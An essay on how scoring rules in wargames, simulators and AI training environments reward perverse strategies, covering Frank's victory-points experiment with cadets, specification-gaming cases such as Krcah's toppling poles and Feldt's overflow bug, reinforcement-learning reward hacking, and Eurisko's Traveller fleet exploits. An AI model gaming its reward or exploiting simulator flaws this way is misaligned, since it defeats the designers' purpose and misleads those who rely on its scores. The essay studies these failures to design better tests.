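# Scoring Rules in Wargames, Simulators and AI Training Environments: How They Teach Bad Strategies and How to Design Better Ones

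## What a score does in a wargame, a simulator and a training environment

Armed forces, airlines and AI developers train and test in artificial worlds, where bad decisions do little harm. Officers move counters across a map, pilots fly simulators, and a program may play a computer game millions of times. Most of these worlds have a scoring rule, a procedure that turns what happened into points, a grade or a verdict. They also have a purpose, which is what the designer wants the exercise to teach, test or find out. People easily confuse the two because a good scoring rule tracks the purpose most of the time. But a player who works hard for points sometimes finds a perverse strategy, a way to score well that defeats the purpose.

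### Wargames, umpires and victory points

In a wargame, players on opposing sides make decisions that shape the game's events and are shaped by them, without moving real forces. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, takes this definition from the analyst Peter Perla and adds that a computer simulation is not a wargame by itself, because a wargame needs human players. The modern form comes from Prussia, where, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules for it in the 1820s. The chief of the general staff brought it into the army after a demonstration in 1824.

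Armies use wargames to teach, to analyse plans and to rehearse. In a teaching game, officers practise decisions against an opponent who wants them to fail. In an analytical game, planners look for a plan's weak points. In 1905 Major General Grierson of the British Army ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game the crossing took 34 days, and by then the Germans had won. In a rehearsal, an organisation practises work it expects to do, and the lessons can be mundane. Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally and could not assume it would arrive.

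One game can do several of these jobs, but Francis McHugh's 1966 US Naval War College manual on wargaming advised designers to pick a main one, either giving commanders experience of making decisions or giving them information for making decisions. The choice affects how to score the game, because points that keep students competing hard may be no help to an analyst judging whether the plan would work.

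Adjudication means deciding whether an action such as an attack succeeds. In rigid adjudication, the outcome is determined by fixed rules, tables and often dice. In free adjudication, an umpire decides by professional judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the rules but can overrule them. The *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, the French joint doctrine centre, pairs analytical games with rigid rules and educational games with rigid or semi-rigid ones. Rubel's account of the difference between rigid and free games helps explain this pairing. When fixed rules determine the outcome, an analyst can trace the result back to the decisions that caused it, provided the rules represent combat well. In a free game, umpires may need the players to reach a certain situation by a certain time, and may invent plausible events to get them there. Such a game can expose a defect in a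 plan, but it can't show who would win. A weakness of fixed rules is that players can study them.

Many wargames add victory points, which players earn for holding places, destroying units or meeting other stated conditions. Once adjudication has determined whether the attackers took a hill, victory points determine how much the hill was worth. The points are useful because an exercise stops long before a war would, and the players want to know who was ahead. One experiment with Swedish cadets ran games with and without victory points to test how much they change the way people play.

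### Simulators and reinforcement learning

Military writers classify simulations by whether the people and equipment are real. In a live simulation, real people use real equipment. In a virtual simulation, such as a flight simulator, real people use simulated equipment. In a constructive simulation, both the people and the equipment are simulated. Training simulators are mostly virtual, and their scoring rule may be an instructor's grade, a pass mark or a count of hits.

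Constructive simulations can also train AI, usually by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The program is the agent. At each step it receives a description of the situation and takes an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. A run from start to finish, such as one game of chess, is an episode. The agent's policy is its way of choosing: for every situation, how likely it is to take each available action. Training adjusts the policy so that the total reward over an episode, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, goes up on average. (Many designers also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so that sooner counts for more.)

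The reward function, which produces these numbers, is the agent's scoring rule, and small choices in it matter. Suppose a designer wants a robot to leave a maze quickly and gives it 1 point for getting out and 0 for everything else. If later rewards aren't reduced, escaping after ten steps earns the same total as escaping after ten thousand, so the score doesn't favor speed. Adding a reward of −1 for every step spent inside would make faster escapes score higher.

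Agents also search much more extensively than people do. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, trained "artificial commanders" for the US Army Research Laboratory. They needed simulators that run faster than real time because the training often takes millions of simulated steps, far more practice than a staff college gives a student. They also cite an earlier study by Walsh and others, who compared ten games with ten military command processes and concluded that real tasks differ greatly from the games, mostly because the games have fixed and well-defined rules that AI agents regularly exploit.

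### When the best score goes with a bad result

Each strategy has a score, S, and a value, U, which is how well it serves the designer's purpose. A scoring rule causes problems when the strategy with the highest S has a low U.

In an invented six-turn game, a side scores 10 points for holding a certain hill at the end and loses 2 points for each company lost. On the sixth turn, a commander attacks the hill with a battalion of four companies, loses three of them and takes it, for a score of 10 − 6 = 4. A more careful commander sees that the assault would wreck the battalion, holds back and scores 0. The game ranks the first commander higher, yet only one exhausted company is left on the hill, and the enemy would retake it if there were a seventh turn. If the game was meant to teach officers to win ground they can keep, the winning strategy taught the opposite. Raising the penalty to 4 points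 per company does not solve the problem, because the assault then scores −2 and a commander who never leaves camp scores higher, with 0.

Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, reports the same tendency in real games. Players are more aggressive than they would be in war, partly because no one can die and partly because there is no "tomorrow" to provide for after the last move. There is also no tactical commander on the spot to object to a dangerous order. In Cold War games, players on the American side often lost amphibious groups they had left in exposed positions. This is an experienced practitioner's observation, unsupported by measurements, but the mechanism is fairly clear.

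S and U can agree closely across ordinary play but differ at the highest scores, so the player's strength matters. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, where a poorer algorithm would have stayed closer to it. A scoring rule can therefore look sound as long as its players are mediocre. Social scientists call the broader pattern, in which pressure on a measure makes it less reliable, Goodhart's law or Campbell's law.

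### Scoring exploits, simulation flaws and real surprises

A player who wins in a way nobody expected may have exploited the scoring rule, exploited a flaw in the simulated world, or found a good tactic that the experts had missed. People often confuse these three explanations, and the cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) help distinguish them. The cases involve programs that breed candidate designs over many generations and keep the ones that score best.

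A researcher named Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump, and scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that stood still. Krcah then changed the score to the distance between the ground and whichever block had started out lowest. Scores for some creatures rose nearly tenfold, but they still weren't jumping. They were long poles with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air. A real top-heavy pole would also fall over, so the physics was sound and this was an exploit of the scoring rule.

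Feldt's 1997 work on software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier used a score that favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They produced forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and the simulator recorded it as zero. The scoring rule reasonably reflected what a navy would want, but the simulator misrepresented the forces. A simulation flaw is a difference from reality that a player can use regardless of the scoring rule. Human wargames have such flaws too. Rubel's examples of "game artifacts" include an umpire who looks up a result in the wrong weapons table and a display that shows an enemy unit far from its true position.

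The third possibility is a real discovery. Between 1942 and 1945 the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit played out U-boat attacks on convoys. The players who acted as escort commanders watched through a screen that hid the U-boats' tracks and showed only what they might have seen in battle. The first games suggested that the submarines were slipping in among the supply ships and using them as cover, rather than firing from outside the convoy. This proved to be correct.

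If a strategy would not have the same effect in the real world as in the simulation, as with Feldt's brakes, the simulator needs correcting. If it would, but the designer didn't want the result, as with Krcah's poles, the scoring rule needs rewriting. The U-boat finding would hold in the real world and was a result the designer wanted, so it is a reason to change how escorts fight. Krakovna and colleagues count the use of simulator bugs as specification gaming, their term for meeting the letter of an objective without its intent, because the designer's mistaken assumptions about physics are part of the specification. That is a fair point about where the blame lies, but it is still useful to separate simulator bugs from scoring errors, because a designer who rewrites the score to fix a physics bug will probably run into the bug again.

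Telling a discovery from an exploit is much harder, and the distinction matters in several of the cases that follow. Krakovna and colleagues place two surprising solutions on one spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart. In the first, an agent was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. In the second, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, astonished experts with move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move helped to decide the game. Go is an easy case because winning is both the score and the purpose. Elsewhere, the same behaviour can be a discovery for one purpose and an exploit for another. Lehman and colleagues describe a team that wanted a six-legged robot to have many different gaits in reserve in case of damage.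 The team asked a program for the fastest gait for every pattern of foot contact, including one in which no foot ever touched the ground. For that pattern, the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a legitimate find for the team, but it would have been an exploit if the robot had been meant to carry a load on its back.

Checking a solution helps where it is possible. In another of these anecdotes, Babak Hodjat's system solved a signal-routing problem with fewer rules than the task seemed to need. The experimenters suspected a bug, but the solution passed when they ran it on every possible case. It relied partly on the order in which the software evaluated rules. Lehman and colleagues class the solution as valid, which it was on that software, but it might well fail on an engine that evaluates rules in a different order.

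Nobody can test a war plan against every possible case, so people have to judge a wargame's results, and those people have interests. Rubel notes that players tend to "fight the scenario", objecting to the story or the forces as a hedge against losing, and that no one has much incentive to criticise a game in which an organisation has invested heavily. A loser's complaint that the winning move was unrealistic is therefore weak evidence, and so is a sponsor's approval of the move. In August 1990, hours after Iraq attacked Kuwait, the US Joint Staff had the designer Mark Herman adapt a commercial board game to the crisis. In later plays the war ended in two turns with almost no American losses, which put Herman at odds with the Army's own analysts. They could reasonably have suspected a flaw in a hobby game. The short ground war of 1991 supported the game's result, but few exercises can ever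 be checked against a real war.

### Strategies that outlast the exercise

A perverse strategy wastes the players' time if someone uses it once, in a game that no one draws lessons from. It does more damage when the players take a conclusion or a habit away from it.

A wargame's conclusions spread through reports. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, a small cell played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed it to decide quickly and aggressively. This allowed the operational players to strike first, and they won overwhelmingly. The conclusion afterwards was that networks and fast command were very beneficial. Rubel rejects that conclusion because the leadership that made the speed possible was so unrealistic.

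Habits learned in training can carry over to the real task, and researchers call it negative transfer when they make performance there worse. The danger is credible, but there are few good measurements of it. Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, open with the 2001 crash of American Airlines Flight 587, for which US investigators listed elements of the airline's simulator programme among the contributing factors. They found only about a dozen recent studies of negative transfer, most of them in laboratories, and quote an older judgement that convincing experimental evidence is rare. Their own study is based on interviews with ten training experts.

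Some teachers of wargaming are less worried. In *To Learn or not to Learn*, Alme and Hvidsten (2022) argue that the features of play usually seen as obstacles to learning are unproblematic, even desirable, during the game, when students should be absorbed in it. In their view, the harm comes if students do not switch from experiencing to reflecting afterwards. On this view, a student could grab the hill on the last turn and still learn something, provided the discussion afterwards covers what the battalion would have faced the next morning. This is plausible, but the research needed to settle it is largely missing. Bennerstedt and Sjöblom (2026) reviewed studies of educational wargames and found inconsistent and limited methods of assessing learning, too little attention to debriefing and a lack of long-term research.

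Reinforcement learning has no such second stage unless a designer builds one. A student can recognize that a win came from exploiting the scoring rules and discount it, but training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. After enough episodes, the perverse strategy becomes the agent's policy and stays with it wherever it is deployed. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

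## Swedish cadets who played with and without victory points

The Swedish researcher Anders Frank measured part of the aggressiveness that Rubel had noticed in wargame players. In an experiment published in 2014, cadets played the same wargame under the same orders, some with victory points and some without. Those with points wore out more of their force, and the difference was clearest in units that commanders normally keep out of the fighting.

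### Gamer mode

In *Gaming the Game*, Frank (2012) had already studied cadets using a wargame to learn ground tactics. An attitude Frank called "gamer mode" appeared in every session. A player in gamer mode pursues whatever wins the game, even where that works against the lesson. The attitude came and went during play, which suggests that it is a state many players slip into and not a fault of a few competitive ones. The cadets also understood the wargame differently than their instructors expected.

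The doctoral thesis that followed, Frank (2015), *Gamer Mode*, defines gamer mode more precisely, as behavior that is rational by the rules of the game but irrational by the standards of the real situation the players are training for.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that every game depends on a "lusory attitude", a willingness to accept inefficient rules because the game could not exist without them. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but uses a club. Cadets in gamer mode have this attitude, since they obey every rule in the software. In an educational wargame, they also have to respect limits that nobody has programmed, such as not sending a field hospital to storm a bridge, because a real officer would respect them.

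Frank's thesis documents two things that can push players into gamer mode. The first is disbelief, when players stop treating the game as war because it no longer resembles war as they imagine it. In a 2011 study, Frank described cadets playing a commercial strategy game that produced battle results they found implausible. Some of these incidents risked turning the exercise into a mere game, but Frank argued that they could also help, because a surprising result can prompt cadets to look for the reasons behind it. The second is an explicit reward or victory condition, which the 2014 experiment tested.

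### The experiment

The 81 cadets worked in teams of two or three. They played *The Operational Art of War*, a commercial computer game in which players move military units across a map of hexagonal cells (hexes). Frank randomly assigned them to one of two versions, one with victory points on the hexes that mattered to the mission and one with no victory points on any hex. Both groups received the same mission in identical written orders.

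Frank then compared the mean health of the units, on a scale from 0 to 5. The idea is that players who want the ground regardless of losses will wear their units down to get it, so a lower mean is a sign of more reckless play.

The cadets played three rounds. Across all units, mean health differed significantly between the two groups only in the third round, when it was 1.42 without victory points and 1.06 with them. For support units (medical, supply and headquarters), the difference was significant in every round. In the first round, their mean health was 1.62 without points and 1.21 with them. In both of these comparisons, mean health was about a quarter lower with points.

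The average for all units includes the support units, which may account for some of the overall difference in round three. If so, the points had more effect on which units the cadets were willing to commit to combat than on how aggressively they used their tanks and infantry.

Cadets in the group without points also used up most of their forces, with a mean of 1.42 out of 5, even though they had nothing to gain but the completion of their orders. Victory points made an existing tendency worse, and the causes that Rubel listed applied to both groups.

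### Why spending the support units is a perverse strategy

Supply, headquarters and medical units are poor fighters, but they are valuable because of how they support other units. A supply unit provides the fuel and ammunition that other units will use the next day, a headquarters coordinates them, and a medical unit returns some of the wounded to duty and keeps others alive.

In a game with a known last turn, supply units lose their value as the end approaches, and on the final turn they have none because there is no next day to supply. If a supply unit has a one-in-ten chance of taking a hex worth 10 points, attacking with it on the last turn gains 1 point on average, so a player who wants points should attack. But this teaches a future officer to treat the units that sustain a campaign as spare infantry, which is the opposite of what the exercise is for. Medical units add a legal problem,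 because an army that uses them to attack forfeits the protection that the Geneva Conventions give them.

The victory points in this experiment were on ground that the orders made important, and a designer checking them against the mission would probably have approved. But the scoring did not account for the losses involved in taking that ground.

The software also contributed, because it gave a headquarters or a supply column some chance of success when it joined an attack. If it exaggerated that chance, the cadets were using a simulation flaw as well as the scoring rule. But both groups could have used the flaw, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group happened to have more cadets who had noticed it. The points are therefore the more likely reason why one group's support units fared worse.

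### How much the numbers can bear

The experiment was small, with 81 people in teams of two or three, or between 27 and 40 teams. If each match set one team against another, a round had at most 20 matches, and the two sides of a match are not independent, because each side's losses depend partly on how aggressively the other plays. Frank also dropped four matches from round one because the players had not finished them. This was reasonable, since units in a shortened game had less time to take losses, but slow teams may also be careful, and leaving them out could shift the averages in either direction.

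Two groups of units over three rounds make six comparisons. At the usual 5% significance threshold, six independent tests would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time, so the single significant result for all units is weak evidence on its own. The result for support units is much stronger because it appeared in all three rounds, although the rounds used the same pool of cadets and so were not separate experiments.

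Unit health is itself a proxy, and a low figure for a supply unit can have several causes. The players may have attacked with the unit, or they may have left it on a valuable hex to hold the points while the infantry moved on, and the enemy hit it there. Alternatively, the opposing team, which also wanted points, may have broken through to the rear. The first two are forms of the perverse strategy, but the third is just a harder fight. A log of the orders given to each support unit would distinguish these cases, and a log by turn would show whether losses were concentrated at the end, as the argument about the last turn predicts. Frank could also have tested that argument by hiding the game's length from some teams.

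Points on a map motivate players but also give them information. A cadet who sees a number on a crossroads knows that it matters and roughly how much, while a cadet with only the written orders has to work this out. The group with points may have attacked harder because it was surer of where to attack, and random assignment does not rule out this explanation. A third version of the game, with the same hexes marked but worth nothing, would show how much of the effect came from the reward.

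The experiment's largest gap is that it did not measure learning. It showed that points changed how cadets played, but not whether those cadets became worse at tactics or took the habit to their next exercise. Frank argues in the thesis that gamer mode compromises learning because the game itself becomes the subject and displaces the lesson. This is a sensible inference, but the experiment did not test it. All of the experiment's numbers are also compatible with Alme and Hvidsten's position that students should be absorbed in winning while they play and reflect afterwards.

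### Whether the aggressive cadets were wrong

A defender of victory points could say that war is competitive too, and that an exercise that rewards caution may produce officers who preserve their force but lose the campaign. Real commanders have also accepted losses among support troops when they had to. In the Ardennes in December 1944, American commanders put cooks, clerks and engineers into the line to slow the German advance, and few historians call that a mistake.

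This reply somewhat weakens the evidence from the overall figures. Mean health of 1.06 is not worse than 1.42 if the extra losses achieved something the mission needed, and unit health alone cannot show whether they did. To find out which group fought better, someone would have to judge the plans against the orders, ideally an experienced officer who did not know which teams had played for points.

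This objection is weaker for the support units. Commanders in the Ardennes used their clerks in an emergency, to prevent a collapse. In the experiment, both groups had the same mission, so if the situation had required such a sacrifice, the cadets without points had the same reason to make it. They did so less often, or at least lost less by it. The simplest explanation is that the cadets with points made the additional sacrifice to raise their score.

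### Later evidence on points and learning

A more recent experiment outside the military did measure learning. *The interplay of rewards and competition in digital game-based learning* (2024) tested students on computational thinking, the skill of setting out a problem so that a computer could solve it. Some students could earn power-ups, rewards that help a player within the game, and some competed against others. Students who had both power-ups and competition earned the most game points but performed worst in computational thinking, while those who had power-ups without competition earned the fewest points and performed best.

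So for these two groups, the score ranked the students in the wrong order. This comes closer than anything in Frank's data to direct evidence that a high score can go with poor learning. The study involved students and power-ups rather than cadets and victory points, so the result applies to wargames only by analogy. But the pattern suggests that a reward may do little harm until people start comparing themselves with a rival. Frank varied the points but kept the competition. A study that varied both, with officers as players and a test of tactics some weeks later, would give much better evidence of whether the same is true in wargames.

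Nobody seems to have run one. *Educational Wargaming in Higher Education* (Bennerstedt and Sjöblom, 2026) found only fifteen peer-reviewed empirical studies of educational wargaming published between 2014 and 2024. There are more studies of simulations that train people to treat battlefield injuries, but they leave a similar gap. *Game Elements in Military Trauma Care Education* (Stathakarou, Kononowicz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 of them and identified sixteen game elements, of which scoring, narrative and time pressure were among the most common. The studies rarely justified their choice of elements, and none linked any single element to a learning outcome. Designers evidently add scores by custom, without knowing much about their effects.

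### Taking the points away

Frank's experiment in effect tested the obvious remedy, which is to remove the points. It worked to a degree, since support units were healthier in every round without them. Removing points is also easy, because the orders already state the mission. Economists make a related argument for weak incentives in jobs where important parts of the work aren't measured.

Even without victory points, players still think of the game as having a winner, and they may keep their own tally of ground taken or enemy units destroyed. Removing the points also does not address disbelief in the simulation, Frank's other cause of gamer mode, and the instructor needs another way to show who was ahead at the end. Removing them is probably still worthwhile in a course that teaches officers to plan a campaign. It makes less sense in an analytical game with fixed rules, where the sponsor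 needs a stated standard for comparing plans.

In the thesis, Frank concludes that gamer mode is a natural way for students to approach a game. He places the main responsibility for dealing with it on the instructor rather than the designer. The instructor has to respond as it happens, by explaining odd results and keeping the players' attention on what the counters represent.

### How instructors deal with gamesmanship

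In *Assessment Strategies for Educational Wargames* (2021), Kate Kuehn asked how experienced teachers do this. Kuehn, who ran assessment and institutional research at the US Marine Corps University, interviewed four faculty members at one American staff school, read their course documents and observed a faculty day on wargaming. The students were mostly majors with 15 to 17 years of service, much more experienced than Frank's cadets.

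Gamesmanship was the first of six difficulties Kuehn identified, and it took two forms. Students "game the game" when they work the rules for points and neglect the reasoning behind a decision. They "fight the game" when they blame a bad result on a flaw in the simulation and refuse to learn from it. Kuehn concedes that hunting for loopholes is a kind of critical thinking. But it displaces the thinking the course is about and makes that thinking harder for the instructor to see. The teachers also worried that students who win tend to assume they have found the one right answer, when their decision was right only in its context.

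They responded mainly by grading teams on criteria other than the result. One of the school's rubrics, or marking guides, covered planning, framing the problem, solving it, managing risk, and leadership. A team could lose the game and still do well on all of these. A team that won by sacrificing its supply units would have to defend that choice under risk management. Such criteria also apply to whatever course of action a team picks, which is useful because opposing players can take a game in any direction.

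The teachers looked for this reasoning at natural breaks in play: when a team issued its orders, when the instructor reported the results of a turn, and in the discussion after the game. Kuehn suggests adapting the sheets teams use to record their moves so that they also write down their reasons or the risks they see. If Frank's cadets had had to write one line about what the headquarters would be needed for the next day, that might have stopped some of the attacks.

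The teachers phased grading in over the year because a grade in a first game may reflect how quickly a student learns the rules more than how well they understand tactics. Early games could go ungraded so that students were free to take risks and fail, but the teachers expected not to see the same mistakes later.

Much of an instructor's influence is informal. *Pleasure Under Pressure* (Sjöblom and Bennerstedt, 2026) analysed laughter in about 80 hours of recordings of naval wargaming in the Swedish Defence University's officer programme. Players laughed to present a competitive move as clever, or to get past an awkward moment such as a failed mission or simulated deaths. Instructors steered the group back towards the professional lesson by sometimes joining in and sometimes pointedly not laughing. When a team jokes about its lost medics, an instructor who keeps a straight face shows them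 that the loss matters, regardless of the score.

None of this work shows that the methods reduce gamesmanship. Kuehn reports what four teachers believed and did, but doesn't compare classes with and without the methods. The teachers were not satisfied with their rubrics, which some colleagues found hard to apply. A grade for reasoning is also a scoring rule, and ambitious majors can learn to write persuasive reasons for a move they chose for the points. It is harder to exploit than points assigned to a hex, because an instructor who is present can ask a follow-up question. At this school, instructors moved between the teams' rooms and the room where they worked out the results, and about a third of the faculty were in their first year of teaching.

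All four thought the discussion after the game, which is related to the army's after-action review, was the most important part for learning. Several said there was never enough time for it, but that even with unlimited time, students would eventually stop absorbing the feedback.

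## The Traveller fleet tournaments of 1981 and 1982

Unlike Frank's cadets, who had points on a map to chase, players in the fleet tournaments for the science-fiction game *Traveller* only had to win a battle. Even that simple scoring rule rewarded fleets that no navy would build. Douglas Lenat, an artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford University, won the tournament at the Origins convention in July 1981 and won again in 1982, both times with a fleet that a program called Eurisko had helped design.

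### The tournament

Game Designers' Workshop, the Illinois company that published *Traveller*, called the event Trillion Credit Squadron. Each entrant had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 warships. More than a hundred pages of rules covered the costs and trade-offs of armour, engines, fuel, computers and weapons, and designing each ship involved about fifty choices. In 1981 the fleet also had to be able to make an interstellar jump of a set length and collect its own fuel.

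*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a six-round knockout tournament. In each battle, the players sorted their ships into a front line and a reserve, picked targets and worked out the damage. They had so little room for tactics that the fleet designs usually decided the result. The organisers restored each winner's fleet to its original state before the next round.

A player won by destroying the other fleet or making its owner resign. The rule was less clear when a battle dragged on. Doug Housman, who ran some of the tournament play, drafted changes for the following year. His *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982) mentions games of more than 400 turns without a result. In some games the organisers counted every remaining ship, and in others they counted only ships that could still fight or travel.

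### How Eurisko designed a fleet

Lenat had never played the game or watched anyone play it. He gave Eurisko 146 concepts, such as agility, missiles and types of damage, and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with moderate armour and one huge gun. The program then repeatedly altered the fleet, threw out illegal versions and simulated a battle between two designs. After each battle, it compared the winner with the loser and produced several general rules that would each have favoured the winner. To choose between these rules, it checked them against earlier battles and built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others. The surviving rules guided the next alterations.

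Eurisko, for example, lowered the value of energy guns from 500 to 100 on its scale of 0 to 1,000, because dozens of simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. Its most general conclusion was that the right choice in this game is almost always near an extreme but not at it.

Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, which draws on an interview with Lenat, puts the total at about 10,000 battles over several weeks. Lenat says each battle took 2 to 30 minutes. Even at two minutes each, 10,000 battles would take 333 hours, so the figure is believable only if most battles were short or several machines ran at once. Lenat sometimes left more than one machine running overnight. Each morning he read the results, deleted rules that looked wrong and rewarded promising ones.

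### Ninety-six ships

*The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a forum post by collins355, reproduces the winning fleet list. Of the 96 ships, 75 were identical hollowed-out asteroids, slow and cheap, with very thick armour and many small missile launchers. Eleven larger ships carried fuel or heavy guns and stayed in reserve, with ten small craft aboard. Most rivals brought about twenty lightly armoured, fairly agile ships, each with one enormous gun.

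In the battle that Lenat describes as typical, the rival destroyed 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and lost 5. After the second exchange, the rival had 11 ships left and Lenat had 70. After the fourth, the rival had 1 and Lenat had 46. Lenat was losing more ships but less money, because a rival's ship cost about 50 billion credits, a twentieth of the budget, while each of Lenat's asteroids cost about 10 billion. The first exchange destroyed about 150 billion credits' worth of Lenat's fleet and 250 billion of the rival's. A gun that could destroy any ship in one shot was a poor purchase against such cheap targets.

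(The list gives the asteroid's price as 13 billion, which would put the whole fleet well over budget. Players who rebuilt the design in the forum thread *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* applied a 20% discount for ships built in series. If every class qualified, the 96 ships cost about 0.98 trillion.)

Several details of the combat rules also helped. Each asteroid had fifty or so weapon batteries, including a single laser that Lenat says was there only to absorb damage. *HG Starships*, a 1995 exchange between Munn, Clark and other players, suggests that this worked because the defender chose which system within a category took the hit, so a useless weapon served as armour. Missiles weighed nothing and never ran out, as Housman complained, while the enormous guns lost power too quickly under fire to be worth their price. These are flaws in the simulation. A real admiral, for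 example, can't choose which gun the enemy hits.

The fleet also benefited because the organisers scored each battle separately. An asteroid held 555 tons of fuel internally and could carry another 5,550 in drop tanks, which a ship jettisons after using the fuel in them. Kenneth Hagler, a player in the 1995 exchange, noticed that no ship in the fleet could leave without these tanks. An enemy could shoot them off, withdraw and wait a month for the whole force to run out of fuel and surrender. Hagler granted that this did not matter in a one-shot tournament. Losing half the fleet did not matter either, because the organisers restored it. The fifty ships that Lenat lost in a typical battle would have carried about 6,500 people, whose deaths did not affect the score.

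Lenat's fleet could also recover from a losing battle. In one simulation, a lifeboat had been the only survivor of a beaten fleet, and nothing could hit it round after round. Based on this, Eurisko designed a small, very agile craft that could hold the front line alone while the rest of the fleet withdrew, repaired itself and came back. It also designed a ship to destroy such craft, with no armour, the slowest possible engines and one gun that was easy to aim. In the final, Lenat explained to the opponent that the battle could restart as often as necessary until Eurisko's side was ahead. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

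### Where the accounts conflict

Lenat and Johnson describe the unhittable craft as a single unarmed ship, but the published list has seven, each with a missile bay. Lenat also reports that Eurisko gave a crew of 101 to ships that needed only 99. A hit on the crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 101 fell to 100, which was still enough to run the ship. No ship in the 1981 list has a crew of 101, although one entry is blank, so this design may belong to the 1982 fleet or may never have competed.

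The dates of the rule changes are also uncertain. Lenat (1983) writes in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* that Eurisko equipped fighters to carry themselves into battle and then jettison the extra equipment, and that the publishers banned this for 1982. The other paper dates the ban on drop tanks to 1983. The two accounts conflict if the extra equipment was mainly drop tanks.

Some later retellings wrongly describe the 1981 winning fleet as a swarm of small, nimble ships. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) points out that people often confuse it with the 1982 fleet, which was fast and unarmoured. The same blog also qualifies Lenat's claim to have become the top-ranked player in the United States, because there were three separate tournaments in 1981, each with a different winner, and no play-off.

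### How much the program contributed

Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit and Eurisko 40 percent, and added that neither could have won alone. The split was only his impression. By his account, the program produced all the novel designs, and he noticed the value of some that it had underrated. One of these was the self-transporting fighter, which Eurisko came across more or less by accident.

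A successful replication with simpler software would show that Eurisko's elaborate machinery was unnecessary, but the attempts have not got that far. In the forum thread *Eurisko and TCS*, players argued over whether a plain battle simulator would be enough to find good fleets. One participant had written most of a simulator that chose targets at random, but had never finished the code for a full round of combat. Another objected that a simulator would also need a way to decide when to commit the specialist ships. Eurisko's code became available only after Lenat's death in 2023, according to a wiki entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, so for decades people trying to replicate its results could not consult it.

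The results from 1981 are better evidence, and they indicate that people could find the main idea without Eurisko. The runner-up at Origins had a similar but less extreme fleet, and nothing suggests that a program like Eurisko had designed it. Housman wrote a few months later that "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles had won the year's tournaments. Hobby Pages describes the winners of the other two tournaments as conventional, but Housman was closer to the events.

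Using a computer did not guarantee finding it, either. The game's designers had modelled the game with linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of purchases under a budget, and concluded that about twenty giant ships were best. Linear programming assumes that benefits grow in proportion to spending, so it could easily miss a threshold such as the thickness of armour that stops every energy gun. The opposing fleet in the final had heavy armour and few large weapons, but it had no unhittable craft and no ship that could kill one. The program's main contribution was probably these specialist ships.

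### New rules and new loopholes

For 1982 the organisers banned repairs, which made the unhittable craft almost useless. They also slowed the exchange of ships between the front line and the reserve. Lenat had armed the fuel ships that the rules kept in reserve, so they could swap places with damaged ships at the front.

Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so before the tournament, which would have been too late for Eurisko to search from scratch. But many of Eurisko's general rules still held, and it quickly produced a new kind of fleet that also won. Lenat may have had some earlier warning, because a copy of Housman's draft, filed in February 1982, survives from a computer directory labelled with Lenat's initials.

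Lenat writes that the new rules introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One let a damaged ship fire on itself and sink, which helped its owner because a slow ship lowered the agility of the whole fleet. Some players doubt this story because the published rules allow ships to fire only on the enemy, but the tournament may have had its own rules. Decades later petedavies, a player trying to reconstruct the events, was still asking whether it did. Lenat does not say whether any ship fired on itself in a match, and nobody seems to have found a list of the 1982 fleet.

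Housman's draft would have penalised this trick. It allowed players to abandon damaged ships, but it decided unfinished battles by the percentage of their fleet's value each player had lost, counting abandoned and destroyed ships at full value. It is unclear whether the organisers adopted either proposal.

### Whether patching could have worked

Each patch could stop the exploit it was aimed at, as the ban on repairs did. But a new rule also interacts with all the old ones, so adding one to a set of 200 creates 200 new pairs, any of which might contain a loophole. An annotator of Housman's draft immediately noticed that a new rule for concentrated fire might let a player hide a huge warship between two fighters.

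Housman tested the changes in consolation games and reported that players liked them. This was a weak test because players already out of the tournament have little reason to search the rules for loopholes. Patching would have been more likely to work if the publishers had run a search like Eurisko's on each draft of the rules, or had asked Lenat to attack it before printing it. According to Lenat, whose account some players dispute, they instead asked him not to compete again and said they would end the tournaments if Eurisko won in 1983.

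The tournament rewarded a player who won with one ship left as much as one who won with ninety, and even a thorough search would not have changed that.

### Making losses carry over

Players in another forum thread, *What is a Safari Ship?*, sketched a different tournament in which the survivors of each battle would have to jump to another star system for the next one. A fleet that could not get there would forfeit. This change would make fuel, crews and damaged ships matter without a separate rule for each. After the typical battle, Lenat would have had 46 ships left, only 25 of them asteroids, and no way to move them without new drop tanks.

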